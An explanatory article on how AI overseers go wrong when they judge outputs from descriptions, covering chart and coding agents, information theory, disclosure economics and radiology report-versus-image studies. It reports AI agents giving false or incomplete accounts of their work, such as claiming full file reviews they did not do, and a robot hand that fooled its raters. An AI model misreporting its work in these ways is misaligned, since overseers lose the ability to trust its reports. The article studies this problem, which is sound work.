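# What overseers miss when they judge AI outputs from descriptions instead of the outputs themselves

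## What does it mean to judge an output from a description?

People who supervise AI systems often judge a system's work by reading a description of it. A developer might accept a code change after reading only its summary, or a manager might approve an analysis after reading only the covering note. This saves time but goes wrong when the description differs from the work in a way that matters to the decision.

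Suppose a sales manager gives an AI agent a spreadsheet and asks for a chart of last year's monthly sales. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code and editing files. The agent returns an image file with the message "Chart done, all twelve months plotted." But the chart has only eleven bars. August is missing because the agent's code merged two tables and discarded the rows that had no match. The manager reads the message and forwards the file.

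The chart is the *artifact*, the original form of the output being judged. An artifact can also be a photograph, a rendered web page, a code change or the full log of an agent's run. The message is a *description*, a text that stands in for an artifact. The agent, which wrote the message, is the *describer*. The manager is the *overseer*, the person or AI system that judges the output. An AI model acting as overseer is a *judge model*. The manager judged the chart from the message alone, which is *description-only judging*. Opening the file and counting the bars would have been *direct inspection*.

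Errors of this sort are common in real data work. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent losing a whole year of data in a table merge that ran without an error message. It also examines 580 runs in which an agent called DS-STAR scored zero on standard test tasks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. *DV-World* (2026), a test suite for chart-making agents, attributes about half of the errors in newly created charts to inaccurate data and only about a tenth to the structure of the chart. So a wrong chart often looks fine, and opening the file helps the manager only if they also count what is in it.

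In long agent runs, it is less obvious which text is the artifact because everything the agent leaves is text. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes these texts by their origin. The agent wrote its plan and closing report, whereas the log is the sequence of tool calls it executed. The log is therefore the artifact, and the report describes it.

### A text about the output, or a text as the output

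In the sales case, the text stands in for the output. The manager wants a chart and could discard the message after opening the file. With an AI-written X-ray report, the text is itself the output the hospital wants, and an overseer can read all of it. But the overseer may not have the X-ray image, and without it nobody can tell whether "no fracture" is true. The report has to match the image, so direct inspection here means judging the report with the image in view, even though the overseer isn't grading the image.

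A description of an output is easy to confuse with an output that is itself a description, but an error means something different in each case. A false caption doesn't change the quality of the chart, and the overseer's mistake is to apply a verdict on the caption to the chart. A false sentence in an X-ray report is a defect in the output, because the report is the output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes programming work from the agent's report on it. An agent can report an unfinished task accurately, and it can finish a task and describe it wrongly.

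Some documents give the overseer both an output and a description of how the agent produced it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service. The agent's findings are the output, and they are about files the overseer has not opened. If the agent adds that it read every file, that sentence describes its run. The overseer has to go back to the files to check the findings, but needs only the log to check the claim about the run.

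### Four ways a verdict goes wrong

"All twelve months plotted" is a *false claim*, a statement that is not true of the artifact. If the agent had written only "Chart attached," the failure would have been an *omission*, which means leaving out a relevant fact. "The chart covers the year" is vague. The manager may take it to mean every month, but it is still arguably true of a chart that runs from January to December with a gap. "The spreadsheet has twelve months of sales; chart attached" is entirely true, but a hurried manager could conclude that the chart shows twelve months.

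False claims are the easiest to document. A user whose complaint appears in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had. Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also counted claims as unfaithful if they went beyond what the agent's records support, whether or not they were true. *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (2023) sorts errors in chart captions into wrong values, wrong labels, wrong magnitudes, and material that appears nowhere in the chart.

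Omissions are harder to catch because the overseer has no sentence to check and must already suspect the missing fact. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people without training in data visualization make charts with ChatGPT. Two of them received nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one chart and added them up for the other, and it often made such choices without disclosing them. Smyth and colleagues counted omissions and false claims separately. In 774 of their runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted that the review was partial in only the remaining fifth.

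Vague wording overlaps with both. Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT described visual impressions, such as a "sharp decrease", for 53 of 178 charts, and gave facts that a reader could check directly, such as a maximum, for only 9. Under the 2023 caption typology, "sharp" is a magnitude error if the chart shows a smooth change, but many cases will be less clear.

Even when a description is correct, an overseer can misread it. An agent made this mistake in one of the cases that Yang, He and colleagues collected. It ran a tool that checks code for errors and style problems, but kept only a summary line from the output: 236 files checked, no fixes applied. It then told the user "All clean." The line was accurate, but it meant only that the check had run. The check could still have found problems, and a later one turned up a formatting error.

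In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner measurement by having a text-only model answer multiple-choice questions about images from captions alone. To test the reader, they withheld the caption, so that the right response was always "Cannot answer from the caption." The model they settled on chose that response 92.61% of the time and otherwise picked an answer that no text supported. Direct inspection also leads to misreadings. Participants in the ChatGPT study wrote down 11 factually wrong conclusions of their own, ten of them from badly designed charts.

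CaptionQA scores misleading captions lower than incomplete ones. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "Cannot answer" earns 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of real options. With four options, that is 0.30, slightly more than the average for a blind guess. This ranking is sensible when the reader has a specific question and can notice that the caption doesn't answer it, but less so for the sales manager, who never thought to ask about August. If an overseer approves everything that raises no concern, an omission is as harmful as a false claim.

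### Who writes the description

The maker of the artifact knows most about it and has the most to gain from approval. An AI agent gains during training, when a favourable verdict reinforces whatever it did. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees only a convincing summary may rate an honest admission of partial work below a claim of completeness, in which case training would penalize disclosure. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

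A third party, such as a colleague who summarizes someone else's code change, has less at stake than the maker in whether the artifact passes. But third parties have reasons to finish quickly, and they may just repeat what the maker told them. In documentation that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents (helper agents to which it assigns parts of a task) without verifying them.

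Automatic tools, such as captioning models and code checkers, usually have no stake in the verdict, but they report only what their designers built them to report, so they can miss things. The tool's report can also reach the overseer through the maker of the output. In the "All clean" case, the agent filtered the tool's output and added its own interpretation of what was left before passing it to the user.

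### Why overseers rely on descriptions

Supervision by description is part of what AI safety researchers call *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI work that is too long, plentiful or difficult for people to check in full. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues illustrated the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be trained on how happy the user would be after examining the office for a few hours. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so the trainers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt would be rewarded for hiding the mess under the rug.

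In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues instead emphasize difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Descriptions have a use under either definition, to save time or to make expert work intelligible. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield expect that, at least in AI development, the volume of work will overwhelm human overseers long before the work exceeds expert understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much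 code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

Using AI models as judges saves human time, but there are still reasons to give the judge a description instead of the output. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends delegating routine oversight to cheaper AI systems because human review of every action would cost too much, though it acknowledges that these systems will be less accurate. Having a judge model read one paragraph costs even less than having it read a log of several hundred steps. Some judge models accept only text, so an image has to be captioned before they can judge it. A caption can also protect privacy by leaving out faces and names visible in the image.

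Overseers can face much the same problem when they have the output itself. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people with limited time, attention or care may have only a partial view even when all the information is available. The stand-in for an output can also be an image. The 2023 paper describes an experiment in which people trained a robot hand to grasp an object by rating two-dimensional renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of toward the object, and the raters could not tell the difference in the renderings.

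A description always leaves something out, but people who have no time to read the full output can still do better with a flawed description than without one. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and let them question an unreliable AI assistant about the text. On this task and a set of specialist exam questions, people with the assistant scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they did unaided and about 10 points higher than the assistant alone. The experiment was small, with results from four people per task.

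### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Studies of how well overseers do repeatedly use four measures. Suppose direct inspection of 100 charts finds 20 defective. An overseer who has read only the captions flags 15 charts as defective, 12 of them correctly.

| | Defective on inspection | Sound on inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags the chart | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Overseer approves the chart | 8 | 77 | 85 |
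| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 12 of 15, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of real defects that the overseer flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.96 / 1.40, or about 69%. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two when they differ. An overseer who flagged all 100 charts would have 100% recall but 20% precision, and an F1 of only 33%.

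*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of verdicts after allowing for chance. The overseer and the inspection agree on 12 + 77 = 89 charts, a rate of 0.89. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would have an expected agreement rate of 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.71. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.62. An overseer who approved everything would agree with the inspection on 80 charts and have a kappa of zero. Researchers also use kappa to compare human annotators. In the study of coding agents' work reports, two authors sorted claims into eleven types with an average kappa of 0.757.

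Precision depends heavily on how common defects are. If only 5 charts in 100 were defective and the overseer flagged defective and sound charts at the same rates as before, precision would fall from 80% to about 46%, because most of the flagged charts would be sound. A figure from a test set with many planted errors may therefore overstate the precision of an overseer who will mostly see good work.

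The invented numbers are close to a real result. Yang, He and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra work reports by coding agents, together with the logs behind them, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Its precision was 78.75% and its recall 59.71%, so it missed about four in ten unfaithful claims even with the logs. A detector they built around known patterns of misreporting reached 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall. They also report *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. When asked the simple question, the model had a macro-F1 of 80.42%, but its F1 for unfaithful claims, the ones an overseer needs to catch, was only 67.92%.

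## Why does a description lose information, and when can it still help?

An overseer who has the output can always write a description of it and judge from that, but cannot recover the output from a description alone. Two theorems make this advantage precise, but both rest on conditions that real oversight often doesn't meet, which is why a description can still help.

Let Y be the quality the overseer wants to judge, for instance whether a chart is sound or defective. Let X be the artifact and D the description. If the describer works from the artifact alone, quality can affect the description only through how the chart looks. The three variables then form a chain, Y → X → D, so D and Y are independent given X.

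### The data processing inequality and Blackwell's theorem

*Mutual information*, written I(Y; X), measures how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. The *data processing inequality* holds for any such chain:

I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; X)

However careful the describer is, a description of a chart cannot contain more information about the chart's quality than the chart itself does. It contains as much only if it keeps everything in the chart that bears on quality. If the fonts don't affect quality, for example, the description can omit them without losing any of that information.

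The statistician David Blackwell connected this kind of loss to decisions. He called any source of evidence about an unknown state an *experiment*, so the chart is one experiment on quality and its caption is another. Let μ be the table of probabilities of each possible chart given each quality, and Q the table of probabilities of each caption given each chart. If the describer sees only the chart, the probabilities of each caption given each quality are ν = μQ, and statisticians call ν a *garbling* of μ. Blackwell's theorem is that ν is a garbling of μ exactly when every ideal decision maker does at least as well with μ as with ν, whatever their prior beliefs and however bad each mistake would be for them.

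Half of the proof is short. An overseer with the chart could follow the describer's rules to write a caption, put the chart away and judge from the caption, so the chart allows every result that the caption allows. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and covered the general case in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). When outputs are either sound or defective, the comparison depends only on the rates of false alarms and missed defects. At any given rate of false alarms, an ideal overseer with the artifact misses no more defects than one with the description.

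An example in QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, can be adapted to charts. Suppose half of all charts are sound. A sound chart looks good 60% of the time, unclear 30% and bad 10%, while a defective chart looks good 10% of the time, unclear 30% and bad 60%. The describer may write only "good" or "bad" and tosses a coin to decide how to caption the unclear ones. A chart captioned "good" then has a 75% chance of being sound. An overseer who looked at the charts would be 86% sure that a good-looking chart was sound and 50% sure that an unclear one was. Someone who reads only the captions can't tell these two groups apart, because the coin toss gives some unclear charts the same "good" caption.

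### Describers who know more and overseers who can do less

The chain breaks if the describer knows something relevant that the artifact does not show. Suppose a faulty merge duplicates some rows and inflates the August sales. The chart has twelve plausible bars, and even a careful overseer would find nothing wrong. But the agent saw the table grow by a thousand rows during the merge. If it reports this, the description contains evidence about quality that is not in the chart, and an overseer can judge the work better from the description than from the chart. Having both is better still, at least for an ideal overseer. Counting the agent's log as part of the artifact would restore the inequality for anything the log records, but the overseer would then have much more to read.

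Both theorems also assume an overseer who can extract everything the artifact contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They start from a set V of prediction rules that a particular observer is able to apply. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any rule in V achieves with X in view, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The information that this observer can use is the difference:

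I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If it doesn't, processing can help. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. To a reader with unlimited computing power, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, but a human reader gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

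A log of several hundred steps contains information that an overseer with five minutes can't extract alone, and a good summary makes some of it accessible. This is also why even an unreliable assistant helped the hurried readers in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

But Xu and colleagues' theory requires that the observer can always ignore an input and predict as if it were absent, which guarantees that extra information never hurts. A manager who can't disregard a confident "all twelve months plotted" doesn't meet that requirement, so a false description can leave them worse off than no description at all.

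Looking harder also takes time. In a model from QuantEcon's lecture, a buyer pays for more accurate information, and the first small gains in accuracy are worth very little. The lecture cites a general result by Radner and Stiglitz that demand for information can jump from nothing to a substantial amount as the price falls. Similarly, a quick glance at an artifact may not be worth the time, even when a thorough look would be.

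### What a 60% detection rate means for the verdict

Suppose that 5% of outputs are defective. The description mentions the defect in 60% of defective outputs, and it wrongly reports one in 3% of sound outputs. Call a description *silent* if it mentions no defect. For 10,000 outputs, the numbers are:

| | Defective | Sound | Total | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description reports a defect | 300 | 285 | 585 | 51% |
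| Description is silent | 200 | 9,215 | 9,415 | 2.1% |
| All outputs | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers directly:

P(defect | silent) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.97) = 0.0200 / 0.9415 ≈ 2.1%

P(defect | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.0300 / 0.0585 ≈ 51%

A warning in the description therefore raises the chance of a defect tenfold, but almost half of these warnings are false. Without a warning, the chance falls by more than half, but an overseer who approves every such output still lets through 200 of the 500 defects.

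Whether 2.1% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to miss a defect than to inspect an output. About one silent case in 47 is defective, so if opening an output always reveals the defect, checking the silent cases is worthwhile only when missing a defect is worse than doing about 47 inspections. After an alarm, the threshold is about two inspections. If missing a defect is as bad as doing 100 inspections, the overseer should open every output, so the description cannot change what they do. If it is as bad as doing ten, the description is useful because the overseer should open only the outputs with alarms.

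The 60% is also an average over all defects, so the describer may still miss every defect that matters. Suppose 300 of the 500 defective charts have only cosmetic faults, such as overlapping labels, and the other 200 have only wrong data. A describer who mentions every cosmetic fault and no data error still scores 60%. An overseer who cares about the data then gets no reassurance from a description that mentions no defect, because the chance of wrong data was 2.0% before reading it and is 2.1% afterwards. If the overseer opened only the charts with alarms, they would find no data errors.

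The average information loss in bits doesn't settle which descriptions are most useful to an overseer. A more cautious describer than the original might mention 95% of defects but also raise a false alarm on 30% of sound outputs. Its descriptions would carry only about 0.066 bits of information about whether an output is defective, compared with about 0.088 for the original's. Yet when the cautious describer mentions no defect, the chance of one is 0.4%, compared with 2.1% for the original. An overseer who has time to open a third of the outputs and badly wants to avoid missed defects should therefore prefer the cautious describer. QuantEcon makes the general point that one source can have higher mutual information than another without being better for every decision.

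A description can omit most of an output and still help if it includes the detail the judgment depends on. The caption "eleven bars, no August" leaves out nearly everything in the sales chart, but it is enough for the manager to judge the chart. A long, accurate paragraph about the colours, the axis and the December peak would preserve more information, but it would be useless to the manager if it didn't mention the missing month.

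### Describers who want approval

So far the error rates have depended only on the describer's skill. A describer who gains from approval may also choose what to leave out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with two kinds of model. In models of *verifiable disclosure*, the speaker may withhold information but cannot lie. In models of *cheap talk*, the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it.

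*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates verifiable disclosure with a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this result *unravelling*.

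In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a version of the result for a salesman whose commission rises with sales. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he never sends a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full truth would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The salesman therefore hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

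If this carried over to AI agents, overseers could rely on descriptions and treat every gap as bad news. But the argument needs several assumptions, and most of them fail:

- The speaker cannot lie. Grossman justifies this with free checks after the sale, since the buyer can count the apples and claim on a warranty. An overseer can sometimes do the equivalent by using a log to check whether an agent opened every file. But no log settles whether a review was "thorough", and agents make false claims even about files, as Smyth and colleagues found.
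- The buyer knows that the seller is informed. An agent whose merge dropped August without an error message may not know that anything is missing. Its silence could be concealment or ignorance, and an overseer who always assumed concealment would reject a lot of sound work.
- The buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An overseer who hasn't read the log has no idea how many facts the agent could have reported.
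- Communication is free. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of N facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. The rational buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. A five-line summary of a 300-step run calls for the same suspicion, even if all five lines are true.
- The buyer is suspicious enough. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

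Full disclosure is not certain even among rational players. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broad class of games in which the sender has evidence to disclose. In these games, almost any payoffs the sender could bring about by committing in advance to a disclosure policy can also arise in some equilibrium without that commitment.

Cheap-talk models remove the ban on lying. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. In a standard version of the model, quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to give a score equal to the quality, the describer wants a score 10 points higher, and each one's loss is the square of the difference between the score given and the score they prefer.

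Exact reports cannot stay credible here, because the describer would add 10 points and the overseer would learn to subtract them. But the describer can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30", and the overseer then gives the score in the middle of that range, 15 or 65. When the quality is exactly 30, the describer wants a score of 40, which is 25 points from either. Below 30 the describer prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so lying gains nothing. A third range would not fit, because each range has to be 40 points wider than the one below it. If the describer wanted only one extra point, seven ranges would be possible. If it wanted 25 or more, the reports would carry no information.

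In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a firm asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. Similarly, an agent that wants approval however bad its work is will always say "task complete", which gives an overseer no information without a way to check. Real agents don't always behave this way, and those in Smyth and colleagues' study sometimes admitted that a review was incomplete. The model also assumes that overseers know the size of the describer's bias, which real overseers don't. A rational overseer in the model discounts the bias correctly and is right on average, but an overseer who underestimates it will approve too much.

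AI describers fall between the two kinds of model because overseers can check some of their statements with effort. *Verification Required* (2026) studies AI persuasion in such settings, where checking takes effort or is unreliable. Where a describer falls between the two also depends on its developer. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can gain more users by making their products seem trustworthy than by providing information that makes answers easier to check. Training a model on verdicts that overseers reached from descriptions could also strengthen its incentive to win approval.

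General distrust of descriptions is a poor substitute for checking them. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports on a game in which an informed AI agent could warn others away from a "death room". In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that voiced doubts about the warnings entered the room, compared with 21% of those that did not. The comparison doesn't prove that doubt caused the difference. These agents were also doubting a warning, which a describer seeking approval has little reason to invent. According to the disclosure models, overseers should be suspicious of what such a describer leaves out.

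## How often do radiology reports and X-ray images disagree?

Hospitals keep both the X-ray and the radiologist's report on it, so researchers can measure how well a description matches what it describes. In the main studies, some radiologists labelled the images and others labelled the reports. The two sets of labels often differed, but only some of the differences came from faults in the reports.

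### From X-ray to report to label

A doctor who orders a chest X-ray gives a reason, such as a fever that might be caused by pneumonia. A radiologist reads the image, often with access to the patient's history and earlier X-rays, and writes a report. Its *findings* section describes what is visible, and its *impression* summarizes what matters for the patient. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reprint a report on a lymphoma patient with a fever. The findings include an implanted port and bulky, abnormal contours in the middle of the chest, unchanged from before. The impression is only that there is no sign of pneumonia. That answers the doctor's question, but someone who read only the impression would miss the port and the abnormal contours.

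Training an AI model to read X-rays takes many labelled images, and paying specialists to label them is expensive. Researchers therefore wrote software to extract labels from existing radiology reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations. The labelling program marks most observations as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves them blank if the report's impression section doesn't mention them. Another public dataset, MIMIC-CXR, has 377,110 X-rays with labels from the same program. Models trained on these labels learn to predict what radiologists write about an image, which is useful only if the reports describe the images accurately.

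### Two comparisons of reports with images

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared labels from reports with labels from images for 500 X-ray examinations from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled the images by majority vote, without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. Another radiologist labelled the impression section of each report without seeing the images. Jain and colleagues treated blanks as negative and scored the uncertain labels twice, once as if they all matched the image and once as if none did. Measured against the image labels, the report labels had an average F1 between 0.470 and 0.561 and an average kappa between 0.312 and 0.430 over eight observations.

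These scores need a baseline, because radiologists also disagree when they look at the same image. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, give the average scores of three more radiologists who labelled the same 500 examinations from the images:

| Observation | F1 from impression | F1 from image | Positive on image only | Positive in report only |
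|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers) | 0.863 | 0.93 | 53 | 13 |
| Lung opacity (any abnormally white area) | 0.683–0.686 | 0.86 | 100 | 50 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.638–0.710 | 0.74 | 11 | 65 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.453–0.581 | 0.58 | 26 | 49 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.230–0.595 | 0.69 | 75 | 31 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.422–0.463 | 0.68 | 101 | 15 |
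| No finding | 0.381 | not given | 38 | 40 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened centre of the chest) | 0.089–0.208 | 0.75 | 223 | 5 |

Across the seven observations that have both scores, radiologists who see the image average about 0.75, while the radiologist who reads the impression averages between 0.48 and 0.59. So about half of the shortfall from a perfect score would remain even if the reader had the image. For edema and pleural effusion, reading the impression is nearly as good as seeing the image, provided the reader interprets every uncertain phrase correctly.

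In most of the mismatches, the impression leaves out something labeled on the image. Across the 13 observations other than "no finding", only the image label was positive in 620 cases, and only the report label was positive in 311.

Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, ran a similar comparison on 1,000 chest X-ray examinations. One group of radiologists labelled the images and another the reports. In 239 cases the report label was normal and the image label abnormal, and in 194 it was the other way round. The scores for the four categories, again with the image labels as the standard, were:

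| Category | Positive images | Positive reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foreign body or medical device | 186 | 81 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 143 | 257 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Cardiomegaly | 121 | 37 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

When a report mentions a device, the device is almost always in the image, but reports leave out more than half of the devices in the images. Most reports that are positive for consolidation go with images marked negative by the people who labelled the images.

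The F1 score of 0.69 for "any abnormality" is that high only because abnormal images were so common. Calling all 1,000 images abnormal would have scored 0.84. Of the 317 reports that the second group labelled normal, 239 (75%) belonged to abnormal images, compared with 73% of the whole sample. A normal report therefore didn't make an abnormal image any less likely, and kappa is slightly below zero. However, Olatunji and colleagues chose a difficult sample, and most of its reports mentioned at least one finding.

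On other samples, reports and images agree almost perfectly. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compared normal-or-abnormal labels from the original reports with the consensus of three radiologists on 1,344 X-rays. The labels matched the consensus 98.4% of the time (kappa 0.97). Individual readers also agreed closely with one another (kappa about 0.90), which suggests that the images were fairly clear-cut. The rate of disagreement thus depends heavily on which images and questions researchers choose.

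### Why the labels differ

Jain and colleagues had a radiologist review the disagreements using the image, the full report and both sets of labels. Olatunji and colleagues had two experts review selected cases. Neither team counted how many disagreements each cause produced, so the relative importance of the causes is partly guesswork.

One cause of disagreement in Jain and colleagues' study was a labelling rule. The radiologist reading the impressions had to mark only the most specific condition and leave its broader "parent" condition blank, while the image readers labelled every condition separately. Edema is a kind of lung opacity, so an impression that mentioned edema got a blank for lung opacity, which then counted as negative. Anyone who knows that edema is an opacity can fill in that blank, so the report isn't at fault.

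Jain and colleagues suggest that the same rule explains the very low score for enlarged cardiomediastinum, the parent of cardiomegaly. But by their own counts, at most 65 of the 500 impressions had a positive label for cardiomegaly, so the rule can account for at most 65 of the 223 impressions that missed an enlarged cardiomediastinum. The rest probably didn't mention the enlargement at all.

Radiologists also leave out findings that would not change the patient's care. Olatunji and colleagues think this explains the vast majority of the disagreements in their sample. The reports omitted catheters and surgical staples, age-related changes in the spine, and abnormalities that had not changed since the last X-ray. In intensive care, where patients may have many X-rays in a row, Jain and colleagues found that reports do not consistently mention an enlarged heart unless something important has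 changed. Leaving out old staples helps the treating doctor, but someone who uses the report to check whether an AI model detects staples will wrongly mark correct answers as errors.

Some findings are in the full report but not in its summary, called the impression. One patient's findings section mentioned cardiomegaly but the impression did not, so the radiologist who saw only the impression marked the patient negative for cardiomegaly. The full report was a good description in this case, and the information was lost in the summary.

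Reports can also contain information that the image does not. One report noted "decreased pulmonary edema", a comparison with an earlier X-ray. The image readers, who had no earlier X-ray, saw too little fluid to call it edema. Jain and colleagues think such comparisons explain many of the 49 edema cases and 65 effusion cases in which only the report was positive. But the extra knowledge can also mislead, because a radiologist who expects edema may be more likely to see it. Jain and colleagues describe access to the patient's history as a source of bias.

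Borderline cases produce disagreement even when nobody has made a mistake. One report mentioned a "possible small right pleural effusion". The report reader labelled the case positive, the image readers labelled it negative, and a later review judged it borderline. The word "possible" accurately expressed the doubt in the report, but the positive label left it out.

Finally, some reports are wrong. One omitted a pleural effusion that was visible on the image, and someone reading only the report could not have caught the omission. Olatunji and colleagues rarely found obvious errors, and some of these errors came from the people labelling the images or the reports.

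In large datasets, software reads the reports to label the images, which adds another source of error. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 120 images from each of two datasets, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the public labels. They then looked up the reports for the disputed images. In the Stanford dataset, the report supported the radiologist's correction in 64 of 70 cases, so in those cases the software had misread an accurate report. It had labelled the lymphoma patient's X-ray as showing pneumonia, apparently because the report mentioned pneumonia while ruling it out.

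### Why the image label is not simply the truth

All these scores treat the image label as correct, but the label is a judgment too, and often a close one. In Elangovan and colleagues' figures, the five radiologists split three to two on 72 of the 151 X-rays labelled positive for cardiomegaly and were unanimous on only 6. A different panel would probably have reversed many of these labels. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, however, 95 of the 253 positive labels were unanimous. The impressions matched at most 30 of the 253, so they missed at least 65 cases on which all five radiologists agreed.

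The threshold for a positive label is also a choice. When relabelling a set of public X-rays for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) could have labelled only findings that a radiologist would report in practice, but chose a more permissive rule. The stricter rule would presumably have made the image labels more like a report.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists separately labelled the images and reports from 650 examinations in Cambridge, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Of the 794 positive image labels across 12 conditions, 469 (59%) had a negative label from the report. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) had a negative label from the image. Most atelectasis labelled on the images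 was absent from the report labels, while most reported consolidation was absent from the image labels.

The two radiologists agreed with each other much more about the reports than about the images. Across four common conditions, their kappa was 0.80 to 0.94 on reports and 0.15 to 0.67 on images. Consolidation had the highest agreement on reports, at 0.94, but the lowest agreement between reports and images, at about 0.22. Agreement among people who have read the same description may show only that the text is clear, so an overseer should not take it as evidence that the description is accurate.

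Fytas and colleagues conclude that neither type of label is better for every purpose. Image labels record only what is visible on the X-ray, while report labels record what a radiologist concluded with the patient's history in mind. For example, distinguishing consolidation from other opacities often depends on knowing whether the patient has an infection or heart failure. The choice of label also affects which AI models look best. Overall rankings were similar, but the model that ranked first for consolidation on image labels ranked thirteenth on report labels. Researchers face the same choice when they grade AI-written reports.

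### What gets lost between the report and its summary

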